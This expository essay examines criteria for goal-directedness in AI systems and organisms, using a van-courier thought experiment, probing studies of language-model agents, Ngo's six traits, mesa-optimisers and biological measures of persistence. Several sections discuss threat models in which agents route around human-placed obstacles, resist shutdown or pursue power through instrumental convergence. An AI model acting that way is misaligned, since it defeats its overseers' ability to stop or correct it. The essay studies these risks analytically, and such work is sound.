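# Criteria for Goal-Directedness in AI Systems and the Role of Plan Flexibility

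## When a system counts as having a goal of its own

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers all study it. It became a practical question in artificial intelligence when engineers began to build agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in a game, a warehouse or a computer's file system instead of returning a single answer. People often say that a chess program wants the queen, or that a navigation app is trying to avoid traffic. This is sometimes only a manner of speaking, but it can also correctly predict what the program will do next. Researchers have proposed several criteria for telling the two cases apart, and many of these rely on plan flexibility, the ability to change a plan when circumstances change while keeping the same goal.

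### What a system is for and what it aims at

A system's design objective is what its builders, training or evolutionary history selected it to do well. Its own goal is what it is trying to bring about. The two often differ, so the design objective is not a reliable guide to the system's own goal.

Insects are the standard example. An ant colony feeds its young and defends its nest, yet no ant needs any notion of a colony. Evolution gave each ant a set of instincts, which together produce the colony's behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In a 2013 talk, *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*, he applied the phrase to natural selection, which produces good designs without a mind, and to Alan Turing's work on computing. Before Turing, "computer" was a job title for people, who had to understand arithmetic to do the work.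 Turing saw that a machine could do the sums without understanding them.

Behaviour that looks purposeful can be rigid. *A New, Better BET*, a work on the theory of emotion, quotes a well-known description of the wasp *Sphex*, which leaves a paralysed cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the threshold and inspects again. On one occasion she did this 40 times. Not all insects are this rigid. *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?* describes how honeybees vary the shape and width of their wax cells as needed, and *Insect-Inspired Robots* reports that they fly new shortcuts between places they already know.

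Software shows the same gap. An image classifier separates cats from dogs without understanding what the sorting is for. A share-trading program could amass a fortune, as its owners intended, without representing what money does in the world. In 2020 it was reasonable to guess that the strongest game-playing programs, AlphaStar (for *StarCraft II*) and OpenAI Five (for *Dota 2*), also won without understanding what winning was or how their moves led to it. That guess looks less safe now, but explaining why requires a few more terms.

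### Three couriers

Suppose three programs each drive a van to deliver a parcel from a firm's depot to 12 Mill Lane. The first replays a recorded route that goes along High Street, over the bridge and right into Mill Lane. The second follows the same route but also has a table that lists a detour for each road the table's author thought might close. The third searches a map for the shortest open route to the address.

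On an ordinary day, all three couriers drive the same streets and arrive at the same minute. Then workmen close High Street, a closure listed in the second courier's table. The first courier stops at the barrier. The second looks up High Street in its table and turns down Station Road. The third removes High Street from its map, searches for a new route and also turns down Station Road. The next day a flood closes the bridge, a closure nobody thought to include in the table. The first and second couriers both get stuck, while the third takes a ring road and arrives late.

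A policy is the rule, learned or written, that a system uses to turn observations into actions. Researchers often write it as π(a | s), the probability that the system takes action a in situation s. The three couriers each have a different policy, but the policies produce the same actions in every situation that comes up on an ordinary day.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define plans as sequences of potential future actions. For them, an agent is planning only if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. By this standard, the first courier has a plan but does no planning. The second has many plans, but the table's author predicted their consequences in advance. Only the third courier does its own planning.

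A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the third courier, it might assign 10 to a parcel that reaches the right door before noon, 6 to one that arrives later and 0 to one that never arrives. On the day of the flood, the ring road scores 6 and waiting at the water's edge scores 0, so the search returns the ring road. One could also write a utility function for the first courier that assigns 1 to its exact recorded string of turns and 0 to everything else. That function would fit the courier's behaviour perfectly without explaining it, so the fact that some utility function fits a system's behaviour is poor evidence that the system has a goal.

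Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now faces. None of the couriers learned from data, but here the recording and the table serve as their training. The closure of High Street is a shift for the first courier but not for the second, whose table covers it. The flood is a shift for both.

The table's author could keep adding rows until the table covers every combination of road closures. With 20 roads that may each be open or closed, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. The second courier would then match the third on every possible pattern of closures in this town. Would the second courier then have the goal of delivering the parcel?

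### Judging from outside and from inside

Whether a system counts as having a goal of its own depends on whether the criterion is behavioural or cognitive. A behavioural criterion concerns only what the system does. The best-known is Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes a goal to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. A courier that looks up each action in a complete table meets this criterion as easily as one that uses a map. A cognitive criterion concerns how the system produces its behaviour, for example whether it compares plans by their outcomes. The courier with the table fails that test because it looks up its actions without comparing plans.

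The great advantage of behavioural tests is that anyone can run them without examining the system's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of these tests. First, failure is ambiguous. A courier that never arrives may lack the goal, or may have the goal and a bad map. Second, a system with a different goal may behave exactly as its makers hope, as long as doing so serves that goal.

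With the couriers, looking inside means reading the code. A neural network has no such code, only a very large set of learned numbers, so researchers use probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated to a goal square in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, each shown to it in full as text. The map they decoded from the model's activity had about 70% of squares right. It placed the goal and the model's own position roughly correctly, but the walls were vague. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Judged by behaviour alone, the wrong moves count against the model having the goal, but given the decoded map, many of them look like the moves of an agent heading for the goal with a poor idea of where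 the walls are.

When the researchers edited the model's activity to shift the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they edited every layer at once, so it remains uncertain how much those choices depend on the map that the probes found.

Bush and colleagues got further with a smaller system. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game responds to moves. Probes of its network nonetheless revealed, square by square, the pushes it would make later. In some positions the internal plan began with a short route that wouldn't work and then changed to a longer one that did, much as the third courier turns to the ring road. When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, the agent followed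 the altered plan. This was the first evidence from a network's inner workings that a model-free agent can learn to plan. It doesn't prove that AlphaStar or OpenAI Five planned, but it shows that the lack of a built-in planner isn't enough to rule planning out.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the philosophers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either approach measures an objective property. They object to behavioural tests partly because the same behaviour can fit goals of different specificity. When a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The same problem arises with the third courier, since "reach 12 Mill Lane" and "reach the person who lives there" predict identical driving until that person moves house. Against cognitive tests, they argue that very different internal states can serve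 the same goal. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

That experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. Raw weights are about the hardest place to look for a goal, and both Arghal's group and Bush's group found goal-related information by reading activity while the network ran. The point about grain is harder to answer. Further tests can separate any two candidate goals, for example by moving the resident and seeing where the van goes, but there is always another pair, and someone has to decide which differences matter. For safety purposes, that decision is often not difficult. It is worth testing whether a system aims to finish its task or to appear to finish it, even if many finer distinctions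 remain.

### Why the answer matters for safety

Suppose the firm wants to stop a delivery halfway. Any barrier on the route will stop the first courier, but the third will treat it as another closure and drive round it. The ability to reroute that makes the third courier useful in a flood works equally well against obstacles that people put there on purpose. If the address is wrong, the courier will be just as resourceful in getting the parcel to the wrong door. Goal misgeneralisation is the learned version of this last failure, in which a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

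The larger worry about advanced AI rests on what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the instrumental convergence thesis. He built on earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. Some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. An agent with a goal for the future is more likely to achieve it if the agent still exists then and still has that goal. More resources and better technology will usually help too. Bostrom therefore concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these things, whatever else they want.

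A modest goal does not guarantee that an agent will limit its use of resources. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, and then to check the count, as long as it expected no greater benefit from another action. But Bostrom adds that an agent without easy ways to acquire resources may find that acquiring them is not worth the effort, and that an agent may deliberately change its final goals, for instance to become a partner others can trust.

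The argument for instrumental convergence is weak where it moves from "useful" to "will pursue". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often treated as one: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well. The logic seems right, but how reassuring it is depends on whether AI systems have such competing concerns and act on them. Thorstad's evidence that they do is partly what language models say. GPT-4o told him that it would not give people tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and that hoarding keys in a game that rewards opening chests would be a mistake. Behaviour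 is better evidence. In the grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and when two equally short paths led to the goal, it collected the key on one of them 67.3% of the time. Nothing was at stake in these experiments, but a model's sound answers in conversation evidently don't guarantee that it will act on them.

Others have narrowed the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in it but suspects that it may predict little, because one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. He adds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to assume a single optimiser with one overriding goal, whereas language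 models give answers that suggest different and even inconsistent values depending on the prompt. This is a fair description of a chatbot across many conversations, but it is less reassuring about an agent working on one long task, which may keep a single goal throughout.

Convergence becomes dangerous, then, only when a system's final goals are large enough in scale for extra resources and continued operation to help, and when the system recognises those means and pursues them even where they lead to extreme outcomes. The third courier has a goal by most criteria but meets neither condition. Staying switched on is useful for delivering a parcel, yet the courier will do nothing to stay on, because its map shows streets and no off switch, and the only plans it can form are routes. A courier that resisted shutdown would need, among other things, some representation of itself as part of the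 town, a much wider range of plans, and a goal that depends on outcomes beyond the next delivery. The content of the goal would still matter, since a system with all of these traits might never seek power if its final goal was to remain under human direction.

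## Six traits of a goal-directed system

The requirements for a courier that could resist shutdown come from a list of six traits in *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a 2020 report by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks. Ngo wanted to know whether such a system would seek power, and thought the answer depended on what it means for a system to have a goal of its own. He looked for goals in how the system thinks, starting from an existing cognitive criterion.

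### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition doesn't depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no search; its designer searched among possible caps.

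By this definition, the courier with the map is an optimiser because it searches the possible routes for the shortest one. The couriers with the recording and the table are not. Even a complete table wouldn't qualify, because Hubinger and colleagues rule out any system that merely stores the correct output for each input.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, searches for a network that makes fewer errors by adjusting its numbers a little at a time. Hubinger and colleagues worried that this search might produce a network that runs a second search, with an objective that nobody chose. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and compare it to the human brain. Evolution selected brains for spreading genes, but people also use them to pursue other goals, and some decide not to have children.

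Ngo thought the definition promising but had two objections. The first is that "explicitly represented" is unclear. People pursue goals, yet nobody can point to the part of the brain that holds a score for each outcome, so a strict reading might exclude humans. The second is that the definition puts gradient descent in the same class as a human planner. Gradient descent has an objective and searches for improvements, but it only searches for the next small step. It has no model of the world and does not evaluate courses of action.

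The complaint about gradient descent comes from a difference in purpose. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately include learning algorithms because they want to describe one optimiser producing another. Ngo was asking which systems might scheme for power, and for that question the class is too wide. The complaint about representation is more fundamental, and Hubinger and colleagues partly concede it. They write that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. They also assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but admit that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Hubinger later told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that optimisation is "notoriously difficult to define".

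### What each trait requires

Ngo instead broke goal-directedness into abilities, much as one might break down intelligence. He treated each ability as a spectrum and offered the list as a starting point, without claiming it was precise or complete.

Self-awareness means that the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A model trained on abstract third-person data, such as an advanced physics or language model, might contain a great deal of knowledge about the world without representing itself or its outputs as part of it. There are many degrees between this and full self-knowledge. For example, the courier's map shows the van but not the program driving it.

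A system that plans considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. Ngo's example of a restricted planner is a question-answering system that considers only plans of the form "work out this subproblem, then that one". Developers might impose such limits on purpose, and a capable planner may also leave its ability unused, as people often do. One commentator on the report doubted that developers would accept the limits for long, since a general planning ability is useful for so many tasks.

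Ngo uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes, rather than the moral theory of the same name. People are only partly consequentialist, because they also follow rules about what to do and even about how to reason. A reader added that people also act from habit, instinct and imitation, or because the action itself feels good. Another commentator argued that an agent can follow rules and still be consequentialist, since it may have learned that a rule gets better results than working out the consequences each time. That seems right for an agent that would drop the rule once it stopped getting better results, but many people keep promises even then.

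Scale is sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods. When a reader asked whether this meant valuing the long term more highly, Ngo answered that it meant only that differences in expected long-term or large-scale outcomes sometimes change what the agent does now. This condition is easy to meet, and anyone who turns down a cigarette to protect their lungs meets it. Agents can have the trait to a much greater degree, depending on how far ahead they look and how often that changes their choices.

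Coherence means that the whole system works towards the single plan it judges best. People fall short when they are conflicted or when their goals keep changing. An AI made of separate modules might have similar trouble. The trait applies most naturally to groups, whose members can share a goal to any degree. A reader objected that a goal-directed agent needn't keep one goal forever. Ngo agreed, but thought it had to keep the goal for more than a few minutes.

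Flexibility, the last trait, is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change instead of continuing the same pattern of behaviour. Ngo's definition doesn't require the goal to stay the same. A courier that responded to the flood by abandoning the parcel and going home would also have changed its plan. The kind of plan flexibility that matters for goals therefore also requires some coherence.

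### Why an agent might be inflexible

Ngo gives three reasons why an agent might be poor at revising its plans. It may develop in an environment where one initial plan is usually enough. Planning may take time away from acting. Or many AIs may make a plan together and leave one of them to carry it out, and that AI can follow the plan but can't rethink it very well.

A toy model by Hubinger and colleagues puts numbers on a related trade-off. They measure effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on a system that will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) bits on building a system that does x bits of searching for itself in each situation. The remainder goes into ready-made responses and has to stretch across all N situations. Each situation then receives

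(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest.

Suppose that P is 100 and that building a system able to do 10 bits of searching takes 60 bits. With two situations, ready-made responses alone provide 100/2 = 50 bits for each situation, while the searching system provides 40/2 + 10 = 30. With 20 situations, the figures are 5 and 12, so the searching system does better. The two are equal at six situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their simplifying assumptions are questionable, but it is plausible that the more varied the environment, the greater the advantage of leaving the decision until the situation arises.

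Their second argument counts against Ngo's first reason. If a system only has to solve one very long maze, a list of every turn would take up more space than a general method for solving mazes. Training that favours short programs might therefore produce the general method, which would also work in other mazes. So an unchanging environment can still produce a flexible agent. A penalty on running time would instead favour responses worked out in advance. It is unclear how much this matters for future systems. A commentator on Ngo's report expected machines to think so fast, relative to how fast they can act, that the balance would shift considerably.

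### What the wasp really does

Ngo calls an agent that carries on regardless "sphexish". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word from the story of the wasp *Sphex* and her 40 inspections, and Dennett used the same story in print for 30 years. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) checked the original reports and found that the popular version leaves out the evidence against it.

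The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the 40 inspections in 1879. In another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials, but Fabre decided that these were the exceptions. George and Elizabeth Peckham then tried the test on an American species, and their wasp abandoned the routine after about four repeats in two trials and after seven in a third. A popular science book of 1931 gave both Fabre's 40 repeats and the Peckhams' result in a single paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who apparently took the story from that book, kept only the 40 repeats, and Hofstadter and Dennett quoted his version.

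Many wasps show this rigidity, but far from all. In the most systematic test Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to 15 different positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times. Ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

The visits may also have a purpose. Brockmann thought they were almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner had earlier noticed that some wasps go inside to turn round, so a wasp would have to learn another way of turning before it could skip the visit.

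"Sphexish" is still a useful word for the courier with the recording, which only follows a fixed routine. The wasp better illustrates Ngo's claim that flexibility comes in degrees. It also shows that judging flexibility from outside can be misleading. For example, a programmer who reruns every test after each small edit looks sphexish to an observer who doesn't know how often small edits break things.

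### How far the traits come apart

A system can have flexibility or planning without the other. The courier with a complete table is flexible but does not plan. If the courier with the map runs its search only once, at the depot, then prints the directions and leaves the map behind, it has planned, because it compared routes by their outcomes. It is not flexible, because it will still stop at the first barrier.

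Coping with change and planning are different things, but they are harder to separate in practice. In the interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo said that a system in a narrow domain can get by on memorised rules of thumb, but that long time horizons, a wide range of environments or a shortage of data call for something more than memorisation. The table of detours, for example, would need more than a trillion rows for a town with 40 roads. If a system copes with many changes that nobody could have listed in advance, that is decent evidence that it plans.

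Some of the other traits require others by definition. Scale requires some consequentialism, because distant outcomes can't affect a choice unless outcomes affect it at all. Consequentialism in turn requires at least a little planning, because there must be options to compare. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a program could plan without consequentialism by generating a thousand routes and choosing the first alphabetically. A calculator has no internal conflicts, but Ngo thinks it probably lacks all six traits, including coherence, presumably because it has no best plan for its parts to work toward.

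A reader made the related objection that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together seem to amount to an implicit optimiser, which still needs an objective stored somehow. Ngo partly agreed. He said that his definition relied on the system representing the values of its choices, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had required it to represent an objective function, and that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. The reader replied that the older definition at least made the difficulty explicit.

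A system can rank three routes without containing a general formula for ranking everything, and researchers can look for that ranking in a network's activity when it chooses. This is a modest gain, but they would still have to say what counts as representing a value, which is close to the question Ngo asked about objectives.

### Scoring some systems

Besides the calculator, Ngo roughly assessed a few other familiar systems. He thought a satellite navigator was consequentialist to a limited extent, because it steers people around traffic, and might have other traits slightly. He thought most animals were self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. The table also applies his definitions to the couriers and a present-day coding agent, and it rates the navigator slightly higher than he did.

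| System | Self-awareness | Planning | Consequentialism | Scale | Coherence | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Satellite navigator | slight | some | some | slight | slight | some |
| Courier with a recording | none | none | none | none | none | none |
| Courier with a table | none | none | none | none | slight | some |
| Courier with a map | slight | some | some | slight | strong | some |
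| Coding agent | some | strong | some | some | some | some |

The navigator scores "some" for planning and flexibility because it compares many routes and recalculates after a missed turn. It scores no higher because every plan it can form is a route. It tracks the car's position, but a simple navigator doesn't predict the traffic jam its own advice will cause when it sends many drivers down the same side street. It scores low on coherence because it can't carry out its plan, and the driver may prefer a different one.

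The courier with the map both chooses the route and drives it, and all its parts serve that route. It therefore gets the highest coherence score of the systems compared, although coherence is easy for a program with so few parts that could conflict. It scores low on scale because its goal extends only to delivering the parcel. The courier with the recording scores the same as the calculator, even though on an ordinary day its behavior is indistinguishable from that of the courier with the map. The courier with the table adapts to any road closure that its author foresaw. It gets a slight coherence score because all its detours lead to the same door, but even that is generous, since it never evaluates which detour is best.

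A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results. It can write a plan with many steps, though that plan may not be what drives its actions. It can recognise that its own edit broke a test and undo it, which takes some awareness of its effects. Its fluent talk about being an AI is weaker evidence of self-awareness, because it could have learned that from text. It prefers changes that make the tests pass, but it also follows conventions and instructions regardless of their results. It attends mostly to the current task, and somewhat to how a change might later affect other people's software. It becomes less coherent when instructions from the user, the developer and a note in a file conflict. After an error it often tries another approach, but sometimes it repeats the same one.

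These scores apply to the whole system, including how a model is used. If the same language model is asked for a single answer and can't see the result, it can't revise its plan, so its flexibility drops even though the network is unchanged. Ngo thought that a group of systems could have the traits jointly, even if no member was very goal-directed. A commentator gave the example of a mediocre share-trading program that has its own goal and queries a brilliant question-answering system about what to do next.

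### Self-awareness and scale in dispute

None of the five tests for goal-directedness that other researchers drew from the literature in 2021 requires self-awareness. The commentator with the trading example called the idea of a first-person perspective "very loaded", and expected a system that learns by acting to end up modelling itself anyway, because its own body or outputs are part of every situation it meets. On that view, goal-directed systems tend to acquire self-awareness, but it needn't be part of what makes them goal-directed.

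The example of the courier with the map supports leaving self-awareness out of the criteria. The courier finds its way to Mill Lane in a flood while representing itself only as a dot, and a richer self-image wouldn't make its pursuit of that address any more genuine. Self-awareness would matter for resisting shutdown, and Ngo was trying to explain power-seeking, so he had good reason to include it. As a result, his six traits together describe something narrower than having a goal.

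Ngo held that only large-scale goals make power worth acquiring. A reader objected, much as Bostrom had, that modest goals can also require vast resources, and cited the thought experiment of an AI that is told to settle the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computers to do so. Ngo replied that the objection leaves out what it means to give an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward a system for solving mathematics problems, and during training it can only think about them. It may have learned to solve problems by any means possible, or to solve them by thinking. Similarly, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer of getting one, but people don't usually think of the goal as "maximise the probability that I have coffee".

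Ngo conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad name for this, because it concerns how the agent thinks about its goal as well as the goal itself. Another reader wanted to classify it differently, since the AI that seizes the solar system and the AI that sits and thinks may have the same goal and differ in that the first considers far more kinds of plan. That description fits better if the second AI never considers seizing anything. If it considers the idea and dismisses it as beside the point, the limits are part of its goal. This matters in practice because considering a wider range of plans would remove the restraint in the first case but not in the second.

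The same question arises for an agent whose final goal is to remain under human direction. Ngo thought such an agent might never seek power. A commentator objected that it could have reason to guarantee its own subordination, which would take a good deal of influence. It would have no such reason if its goal were to follow directions within ordinary limits, not to ensure that there would always be directions to follow.

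## Fixed ends and flexible means in biology and psychology

Flexibility comes last on Ngo's list, but biologists and psychologists had long treated it as a main sign that a system has a goal. The two fields used different tests, and a system can pass one and fail the other. Philosophers of biology, following engineers, looked for systems that reach one end by many means. Experimental psychologists took an animal that had one reliable means to an end, made the end worthless, and observed whether the animal still used that means.

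### Steering by error

During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and some other state.

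In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define purposeful behaviour as active behaviour that can be interpreted as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A clock does not, because its hands aren't moving toward any final position, even though its maker had a purpose.

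Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, and used negative feedback to be more precise. In negative feedback, the remaining error controls what the system does next. A target-seeking torpedo turns left if its target lies to the left, and turns less as the angle shrinks. A frog can't correct its strike at a fly this way, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could reach the muscles. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that error controls.

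Feedback also explains one kind of failure. A machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light will swing too far one way, then further the other way, until it misses the light altogether. People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. They are plainly trying to drink, but the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

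But feedback has to come from something. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, and no signal from either could have corrected their course. Even the courier with the map receives no signal from Mill Lane and instead compares its position with an address in its memory.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

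Other philosophers started from the pattern of behaviour. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) and R. B. Braithwaite (1953) looked for behaviour that reaches its end under varied circumstances, and Ernest Nagel settled on two properties, persistence and plasticity. Persistence is the tendency to return to the pursuit of a goal after a disturbance, as when a torpedo chases a passing pod of whales and then turns back towards its target ship. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same goal from many starting points, as when a torpedo can find the ship from the south or the west.

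Both properties belong to the system as it is now, regardless of what its designer intended or natural selection favoured. Wiener and Rosenblueth noted in 1950 that a weapon could turn out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to its designer's intentions. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses a milder case, freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant, but evolution probably favoured the movement for a benefit associated with light levels, such as avoiding predators.

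Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, gave each property a number. To measure persistence, they pick a region where conditions are roughly uniform and count all the moves made there (N) and the moves that reduce the distance to the goal (G). Some moves would do so by luck, so they also work out R, the chance that a random mover in that region would get closer. Persistence is then

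P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

which is 0 for a random mover and 1 for one that never takes a wrong step.

Suppose a delivery van makes 100 moves from one junction to the next, and 80 of them bring it closer to Mill Lane. If half the available turnings lead closer, R is 0.5 and persistence is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If the van is in riverside streets where two turnings in three lead closer, persistence falls to (0.8 − 0.67)/0.33, or about 0.4, because a van turning at random there would also get closer more often.

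For plasticity, Lee and McShea compare the system with a perfect one that goes straight to the goal. They group trips by starting distance, take the median trip length in each group and fit a line through the results. If S is the slope of that line, plasticity is

Q = 1/S

A van that starts 2, 4 and 6 kilometres away and typically drives 3, 6 and 9 kilometres has a slope of 1.5 and a plasticity of 0.67, compared with 1 for a perfect van.

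The researchers tried both measures on *E. coli* bacteria and on a person. The bacteria swam in a channel where a chemical attractant grew stronger towards one end. In a typical stretch, 14,510 of 27,803 half-second moves (52%) went towards the attractant, giving a persistence of 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where the researchers drew the finishing line. In each of 40 trials, the person found a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger and moving along the lines of a grid. Within about ten centimetres of the source, where the heat was usually noticeable, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48, but plasticity was only 0.18.

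The comparison does not show that bacteria are better than people at finding their way, and Lee and McShea draw little from it because the two set-ups were so different. The plasticity scores in particular aren't comparable. The bacterial score counted only bacteria that reached the finishing line, whereas the person's score counted all the wandering before any heat was noticeable. The person also had to move along grid lines, but the starting distance was measured in a straight line, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

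Lee and McShea claim that persistence and plasticity can vary independently. They imagine someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps, nearly all of them in the right direction. That person has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal has low persistence and high plasticity. If Lee and McShea are right, goal-directedness is a matter of degree along at least two scales, so a single number can't capture it.

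Neither scale captures plan flexibility very well. On the day of the flood, the courier with the map might make 10 moves away from Mill Lane to reach the ring road and then 20 towards Mill Lane. With R at 0.5, its persistence is 0.33. The courier with the recording drives straight to the flooded bridge and stops there. If every move brought it closer and waiting doesn't count as a move, its persistence is 1. Measuring distance along open roads would fix this, but whoever measures it must first work out the best route.

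### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl of thick syrup scores close to 1 on both measures, though hardly anyone thinks it is trying to reach the bottom. It rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released on the side, and rolls down again if someone pushes it back up. The syrup keeps it from overshooting.

Lee and McShea avoid the problem by offering their measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score for qualifying. Nagel wanted a definition, so he needed a reason to exclude the marble. He argued that a goal-directed system has several parts that adjust to one another, which the marble lacks. When the target ship moves, for example, the torpedo's sound detector registers a new angle and its steering turns the rudder to match.

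Nagel also added a condition called orthogonality, which Okasha finds "somewhat obscure". Roughly, the things that the system coordinates must be able to vary independently. A torpedo's rudder could in principle sit at any angle whatever sound the detector picks up, so a mechanism must link the two. The force on a marble in a bowl, by contrast, follows directly from the marble's position. But once the torpedo has been built, its rudder angle also follows from the sound by ordinary physics. Whether two things "could" vary independently therefore depends on which changes to the machine one is willing to imagine.

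The biologist Ernst Mayr instead defined a goal-directed process as one that follows an internal program, usually a genetic one, that encodes the end point. Okasha doubts that genomes work like this, because which genes are active often depends on the environment.

A simpler response is to vary the obstacles. If there is a small ridge halfway down the bowl, the marble stops behind it, because it can't go up to get further down. The bacterium does better, since its random changes of direction will sometimes carry it around an obstruction, and the courier with the map does better still. This test ranks the marble lowest but doesn't exclude it. Many systems usually accepted as goal-seekers, such as a simple homing torpedo, would also get stuck behind some obstacles.

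Persistence isn't necessary for having a goal either. People often adopt a goal and then drop it when they meet a difficulty. Okasha takes this as a sign that human action counts as goal-directed because of what produces it rather than because of its outward pattern.

### What the cat would have done

The examples so far mostly involve systems that reach their goals. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) considers systems that fail to. In an example of Scheffler's, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. There is no series of successful hunts to examine, and the crouching would fit other goals just as well.

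The natural repair is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen under conditions that don't hold. The cat is after a mouse if it would persistently chase and catch a mouse that appeared. This doesn't require the cat to actually succeed, and it avoids words like "goal" and "intention", which would make the definition circular. Tugby thinks it is probably the best option for anyone who wants to explain goals in purely causal terms. But he argues that it runs into the same trouble as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what an object would do if someone struck it.

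Suppose that as soon as a mouse appears, the cat's owner will put down some salmon, which the cat prefers. The cat would then abandon the mouse, so the counterfactual is false, even though the cat was after a mouse until the salmon arrived. Philosophers call this kind of interference a fink, after an imaginary device of C. B. Martin's. The device cuts the power to a live wire the instant a conductor touches it, so the obvious test would never show that the wire is live.

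David Lewis's remedy for dispositions was to assume that the object keeps the relevant internal property for long enough to act on it. For the cat, the claim becomes that it would catch a mouse if one appeared and the cat's state of mind stayed the same for the next few seconds. This solves the salmon case, but not cases where the interference leaves the animal's internal state unchanged. Tugby describes a bird of prey that wants to kill but only ever wounds its prey, because they cast confusing shadows where it lives. Its state of mind stays the same throughout, but it would still fail to kill.

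The counterfactual test can also lead to the opposite error, attributing a goal that the behavior doesn't have. The cat crouching at the mousehole would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream.

One could say that the cat would catch the mouse "as long as nothing gets in the way". But then one has to specify what counts as getting in the way, and the list of possible obstacles has no end. If an obstacle is defined as anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes empty, because it means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't, which is just as true of a doorstop.

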